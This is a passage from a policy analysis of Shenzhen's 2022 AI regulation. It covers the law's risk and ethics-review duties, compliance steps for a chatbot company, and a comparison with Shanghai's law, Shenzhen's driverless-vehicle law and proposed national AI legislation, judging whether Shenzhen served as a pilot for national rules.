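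The 2021 draft contained more detail about risk, though apparently no simple test for "high risk". According to DataGuidance's *Shenzhen* (2021), it required organisations to evaluate five kinds of ethical risk:

- AI behaving in ways that go beyond what people planned, understand or can control
- misuse and abuse
- harm to basic rights, including property and privacy
- unfair judgments about particular groups
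- damage to social trust and values

These categories help a company decide what to look for, but they do not show how strictly the city should regulate its product. For example, a hiring tool and a film recommender could both judge a group unfairly, but the hiring tool would usually do far more harm. The final law dropped the five categories. The opening of Article 72 instead requires organisations to review ethical and security norms and assess possible harm to national interests, public security, commercial order, and personal rights and interests. These four interests are easier to connect to existing laws, but they give engineers less guidance. For example, the draft would have required an engineer to ask whether the system could get out of control, which the final wording does not mention.

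No public record of the city's ethics committee has turned up. The AI section of the mayor's February 2026 report, published in the municipal gazette, has one clause on strengthening AI governance and mentions neither the committee nor the grading measures.

The duties the law places directly on companies do not depend on either. Article 69 requires AI companies to include ethical and security norms in their professional codes and to train their AI staff in ethical risks and the law. The Article 72 assessment applies whatever the level of risk, but the law sets no format or deadline for it and no specific penalty for skipping it.

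Article 44 permits trials of some low-risk products, but it is harder to use without a grading system. A product qualifies only if no national or local standard exists for it and it meets advanced international standards. The article excludes areas involving national security, the public interest or personal safety, so a device that identifies houseplants might qualify, but a system that diagnoses patients would not. The city describes these trials as building on graded supervision, so the grading measures would be the natural place to define "low-risk". Until a company can find such a definition, it should ask the industry bureau before relying on the article. Permission for a trial would not replace any required national ethics review or filing.

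### What the chatbot company should do

If the chatbot company trains or fine-tunes a model, it is developing AI technology that could affect public order, so it should arrange a national ethics review before the work begins. It can use its own committee or a service centre. If it only connects its app to another firm's filed model, there is less to examine, and the simplified procedure may be enough if the risks are no greater than those of everyday life.

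Whether the chatbot needs a second review depends on a small difference in wording between the filing rule and the list for second reviews. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), by 解石坡 and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun, explains that a service needs filing if it has either public opinion properties or a capacity for social mobilisation. The list for second reviews covers systems that can both mobilise public opinion and guide social awareness. A service can therefore need filing without being on the list, but a general chatbot that discusses news and social questions could well be on it.

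Even then, the Article 26 exemption probably applies. The chatbot is subject to filing, and Article 7 of the national algorithm provisions already requires companies to have a system for ethics review. But Article 26 only permits the second review to be skipped, so the company should ask Guangdong's provincial authority to confirm that the exemption applies. The city's industry bureau does not make the decision, because the measures define "local" authorities as provincial ones. If the exemption does not apply, the company should allow about 60 days for the two reviews, plus any extensions.

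The company can reuse much of this material for the Shenzhen assessment. The six national headings cover most risks to users' rights but do not directly address commercial order or national interests, so the company should add a section on each and examine its personalised offers in the commercial order section. Since Article 72 does not name an office to receive the assessment, the company should keep a dated copy in case a regulator asks for it.

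## Judging whether Shenzhen served as a pilot for national rules

The Shenzhen law only partly fits what Chinese officials and scholars often say about local AI laws, that they prepare for a national one. The central government invited the city to legislate, and other local legislatures have since adopted its approach to risk. But there is no good evidence so far that any national AI rule was based on it.

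### What would make the law a pilot

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, in *From Local Experiments to National Policy* (2008), described how Chinese reforms often spread. Local officials try something with encouragement from above, and central leaders then choose which results to extend to the rest of the country. Four tests help to separate a pilot of this kind from a local law that merely came early:

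- Did the centre ask for the local rule?
- Did the local rule come before the national one?
- Did officials apply it and leave a record that others could learn from?
- Did national drafters cite it or copy it?

Shenzhen meets the criterion of a request from the central government, though only in general terms. In the 2020 reform plan, the central government asked the city to legislate on AI, but did not ask it to test graded supervision or any other specific rule.

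The NPC Standing Committee also has a more formal way to run trials. In its annual legislative plan, it undertakes to authorise trials where reforms need them (全国人大常委会, 2026). If a trial works, the responsible bodies should propose a new law or an amendment. One such trial, which lets lawyers from Hong Kong and Macau practise in nine mainland cities, expired in October 2026, so the Standing Committee had to consider what to do next. Shenzhen made its AI law under its ongoing power to legislate as a special economic zone, and the law has no end date that would force a similar decision.

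Shenzhen's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 reports that 48 of the city's reform measures have spread nationwide. Its examples of leading reforms include personal bankruptcy, a new way of training exceptional talent and the fast handling of residents' requests, but not the AI law.

### The order of events

The algorithm provisions took effect on 1 March 2022, six months before Shenzhen passed its law, so the law cannot have been a trial for them. Shenzhen had published a draft of its law in July 2021, about six weeks before the CAC published a draft of the algorithm provisions. CAC officials could therefore have read the city's draft, but it had produced no results for them to learn from.

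The deep synthesis provisions are a closer case. The CAC published a draft in January 2022 and issued the final version on 25 November. By then the Shenzhen law had been in force for just over three weeks, which was far too short a time to learn anything from it.

Shenzhen passed its AI law almost a year before the national Interim Measures for generative AI took effect, so it could have influenced them, but the texts show little sign that it did. Lists of forbidden types of discrimination are a good place to look for copying, because drafters have some freedom over what to include. The national list includes age and profession, which are in Shanghai's AI law but not Shenzhen's; nationality, which is in Shenzhen's but not Shanghai's; and region and health, which are in neither. These overlaps are not enough to trace the national list to one city.

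Graded supervision is also weak evidence that Shenzhen served as a pilot. Both the Shenzhen law and the Interim Measures call for it, but Article 23 of the national algorithm provisions had already required regulators to manage algorithms by grade and category.

The CAC's rules also have a good explanation that does not involve Shenzhen. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, traced the algorithm provisions to the Party's alarm at news apps that let algorithms choose what people read.

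| National rule | Timing | Sign of borrowing from Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm provisions | In force before the city passed its law | None, and the law had no results to borrow |
| Deep synthesis provisions | Draft before the law, final version after it | None found; the city's ban relies on national law |
| Interim Measures for generative AI | After the law | None found; the shared ideas have other possible sources |
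| Ethics review measures of 2023 and 2026 | After the law, but they carry out a policy from March 2022 | None found; the national committees review projects, while the city's committee mainly issues guidance |
| Labelling measures of 2025 | After the law | None found; Article 1 cites only national rules |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | After the law | None found; its wording is too general to trace |

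### What Shenzhen learned from applying the law

*AI立法地方探路* (2026), a long report in the state news magazine 瞭望, describes the Shenzhen legislature's inspection of how officials were carrying out the city's AI law. The legislature found that departments were better at announcing uses for AI than at putting them into practice. It recommended changes, which the city included in later AI policies. An official from the legislature's budget committee also told the magazine that AI was working well in government services, city management and the courts.

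This feedback is useful, but it concerns promotion. National drafters could not learn from it how many products Shenzhen had classed as high-risk or what the assessments had found. The grading measures that could have produced such figures do not seem to exist.

Even the idea of announcing uses for AI came partly from the central government. In 2022 the science ministry and five other national bodies encouraged regular lists of settings where AI could be used. Shenzhen then made publishing such lists a legal duty of the city government. In this case the city was turning national policy into law, as local legislation often does, rather than acting as a pilot.

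Even a fuller record from Shenzhen might be a poor guide for the rest of China. In *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), the economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang found that more than 80% of the policy experiments they studied took place in localities that were better off than average. They also found that local politicians put extra resources into the experiments, which the country as a whole could not match. Shenzhen is one of China's richest cities, so both problems would probably apply to it.

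The clearest evidence of copying is between cities. Hangzhou and Guangdong province published draft AI laws for comment between July and September 2026. Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had bills at first reading, and Guangzhou was preparing for a third reading. According to 瞭望, the new bills keep the risk model of the Shenzhen and Shanghai laws. They have Shenzhen's rule for high-risk uses, but for lower-risk uses they have Shanghai's "control afterwards" instead of Shenzhen's "tracking".

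The new bills also give more detail than Shenzhen's law on how to set the grades, and the Nanjing and Hangzhou bills would allow limited trials of new technology whose risks are still uncertain. The Guangdong bill matters most to companies in Shenzhen because a provincial law would apply there too, except where the city's zone regulation validly departs from it.

### The proposed national AI law

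The State Council's 2023 and 2024 legislative plans both listed a draft AI law for submission to the NPC Standing Committee. The 2025 plan no longer named that law and instead listed work on legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, which could mean one large law or several small ones.

The State Council's 2026 plan is more ambitious. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that the State Council intends to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, alongside rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The NPC Standing Committee's plan for the same year is more cautious. It lists AI among the preparatory projects, which the Standing Committee will take up "as circumstances allow", and not among the 19 bills due for a first reading.

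Officials have since sounded keener on a national AI law. On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on an "AI Law", according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, said that the government would sum up China's experience of governing AI and speed up work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the remarks and noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI. The Standing Committee's next session closed three days later, and Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) lists no AI law among the measures the committee adopted. No official draft seems to have appeared by early December.

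For now, the only texts to compare with Shenzhen's are by scholars. A team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institute, published the first in August 2023. That text relies mainly on a "negative list" of AI that no one could develop or release without a government permit. Large general-purpose models would also need a yearly report from an independent body.

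The negative list in the CASS draft is closer to Shanghai's law than to Shenzhen's. Article 9 of the Shanghai law directs the city to explore a negative list for AI research and applications, while Shenzhen's law provides for assessments and warnings but no such list. But Chinese regulators have long used negative lists for foreign investment and market access, so the CASS team need not have taken the idea from Shanghai. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI compared the draft's approach to risk with that of the European Union's AI Act.

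A group that included Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published another expert draft in 2024, and Zhejiang University produced one in October 2026. Zhang told 瞭望 that local laws are exploring the way for national ones, so at least one drafter takes local laws seriously. This doesn't show that her group borrowed a provision from Shenzhen.

Even if scholars borrowed from Shenzhen's law, their drafts might have little influence on the national one. DigiChina recounts that a government office asked a CASS team to work on a personal information law, and the team finished a draft in 2005. The project then stalled for years, and little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. The best evidence of Shenzhen's influence would be an official explanation of the AI bill that named the city, or an unusual provision found only in the bill and Shenzhen's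 law.

### Shanghai's choices on risk and leniency

Shanghai's legislature passed *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022) on 22 September 2022, about three weeks after Shenzhen passed its law. Shanghai's law took effect on 1 October, a month before Shenzhen's. Neither city could have learned from the results of the other's law before passing its own, though their drafters may well have read each other's drafts.

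The Shanghai law is an ordinary local regulation. Article 1 bases it on "relevant laws and administrative regulations", without the reference to "basic principles" that marks a zone regulation. Shanghai still wrote the more adventurous rules on supervision. Article 65 has four main parts:

- The city keeps a list of high-risk products and services and reviews whether they are necessary, legitimate and controllable.
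- Medium- and low-risk products need disclosure in advance and control afterwards.
- Officials explore "sandbox" supervision, which lets companies try new products under a regulator's watch.
- Departments may list minor violations that they will not punish, and use warnings and meetings instead.

Shanghai has a list of violations that go unpunished, so a small company that broke a minor rule there for the first time might just get a talk from an official. Shenzhen's AI law has no such list. Shanghai's ethics committee also has a more practical job than Shenzhen's, since Article 66 requires it to assess the risks of AI in areas such as health and public safety.

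Shanghai did all this without a special economic zone's powers, which weakens the idea that Shenzhen's AI law tested something only a zone could try. National law already lets officials waive penalties for some minor violations, so a city needs no special authority to list them. But Shanghai, like Shenzhen, left the details of its risk grades to later city government measures.

### Driverless vehicles

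Shenzhen used its special economic zone lawmaking power much more boldly for cars than for AI. The Standing Committee of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress passed a law on "intelligent connected vehicles" on 23 June 2022, two months before the AI law. Normally a car model must be in the national product catalogue before it can be sold. Shenzhen created its own catalogue for driverless vehicles that meet the city's standards, and a car in either catalogue can be sold and registered in the city.

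Under the law, if a company sells cars that are in neither catalogue, the city's market regulator confiscates them and fines the company three to five times their value. Testing on public roads without permission carries a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan. If a car in a highly or fully automated mode is at fault in an accident, its owner or manager compensates the victim, and can then claim against the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the harm.

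In May 2026 Shenzhen amended the law, bringing it closer to national rules. The city replaced its own definitions of the three levels of automation with those in national standards. For road tests, national rules now fill any gaps in the city's law. The amendment kept the catalogue and the fines.

Three months later the State Council submitted a revision of the national Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles. Despite the timing, the details don't support the conclusion that Shenzhen tried the rules and the central government then adopted them.

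National drafters were working on rules for automated driving before Shenzhen legislated. NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) notes that a 2021 national draft contained a provision on testing, selling and using vehicles with automated driving functions. The 2026 bill also differs from Shenzhen's law on who is responsible for traffic violations. If a taxi company's driverless car ran a red light in automated mode, police in Shenzhen would deal with the company, as the owner. Under the national bill, they would deal with the manufacturer or importer, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). If the bill passes unchanged, Shenzhen will have to amend its rule or rely on its legislative power as a special economic zone to keep it.

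The public record does not show that national drafters studied Shenzhen's rule and rejected it, though they may have, and that would also be a way of learning from a pilot. Justice Minister He Rong presented the bill to the Standing Committee, and the account of her speech in People's Daily's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026) does not mention Shenzhen. The next place to look is a four-page comparison of automated-driving provisions attached to the Chinese text, which the unofficial *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving* lists as an appendix.

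Other cities also had experience to offer. In explaining a proposed revision of its road-test rules, Shenzhen's transport bureau counted more than 710 licences across China by 2024 for test cars with nobody inside. It named Beijing, Guangzhou and Wuhan as prominent places for such testing, and said it had borrowed from the rules of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Shenzhen's original road-test rules, from October 2022, implemented a 2021 trial standard from three national ministries.

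*Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing* (Yu, Zhu and Zheng, 2025) explains that cities legislated first because the conditions for a national law were not yet in place and local lawmakers could build on an established regulatory framework. On this view, cities were filling a gap in national law, which they can do whether or not national drafters later use their work.

### The debate over local lawmaking

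Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at CASS, argues for local laws in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). He says that because AI has such varied uses, a broad law passed too early could contain little more than vague principles. He thinks China should first solve specific problems with narrow rules, while court cases and local or experimental laws provide experience for a unified national law.

In the same interview, Dai Xin of Peking University credits a different source, saying that China's AI rules benefited from tools that regulators had developed for social media, online games and e-commerce. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) merges the two scholars' answers into one English text, so a reader could easily think that both endorsed local pilots.

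Zhi's proposals also suggest a limited role for Shenzhen. He wants to move algorithm filing, transparency and security assessments from departmental rules into higher-ranking law. If lawmakers agreed, much of the national AI law would come from the CAC's rules.

Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told 瞭望 that the 2022 laws were meant to help the industry get started, at a time when large AI models had not yet reached the public. This fits the Shenzhen law, since most of its articles promote the industry. Wen expects more from the new local bills, whose common safety rules he considers a useful reference for national lawmakers.

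Some of these bills do address issues that national rules have not settled. Jiangsu's would let people demand an understandable explanation when an algorithm in fields such as healthcare or finance may affect their rights. Hangzhou's is meant to stop employers from using AI as a pretext for unfair dismissals. If the two governments publish the results, national drafters can learn from them.

But the bills also repeat national duties on filing, labelling, security assessment and ethics review, and national lawmakers learn very little from the repetition. It could even do some harm, because if ten places each defined "high-risk" in their own way, a company selling the same hiring tool in all of them might need ten assessments. That would work against the State Council's plan, also on its 2026 agenda, for rules to build a unified national market. The experts and local lawmakers whom 瞭望 interviewed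 accept that some questions need national answers, including who is liable when AI causes harm and how to govern services that cross provincial borders. An online chatbot crosses those borders as soon as it launches, so most AI services are hard to trial in a single city. Driverless taxis are easier to trial, because a city can decide which roads they use.
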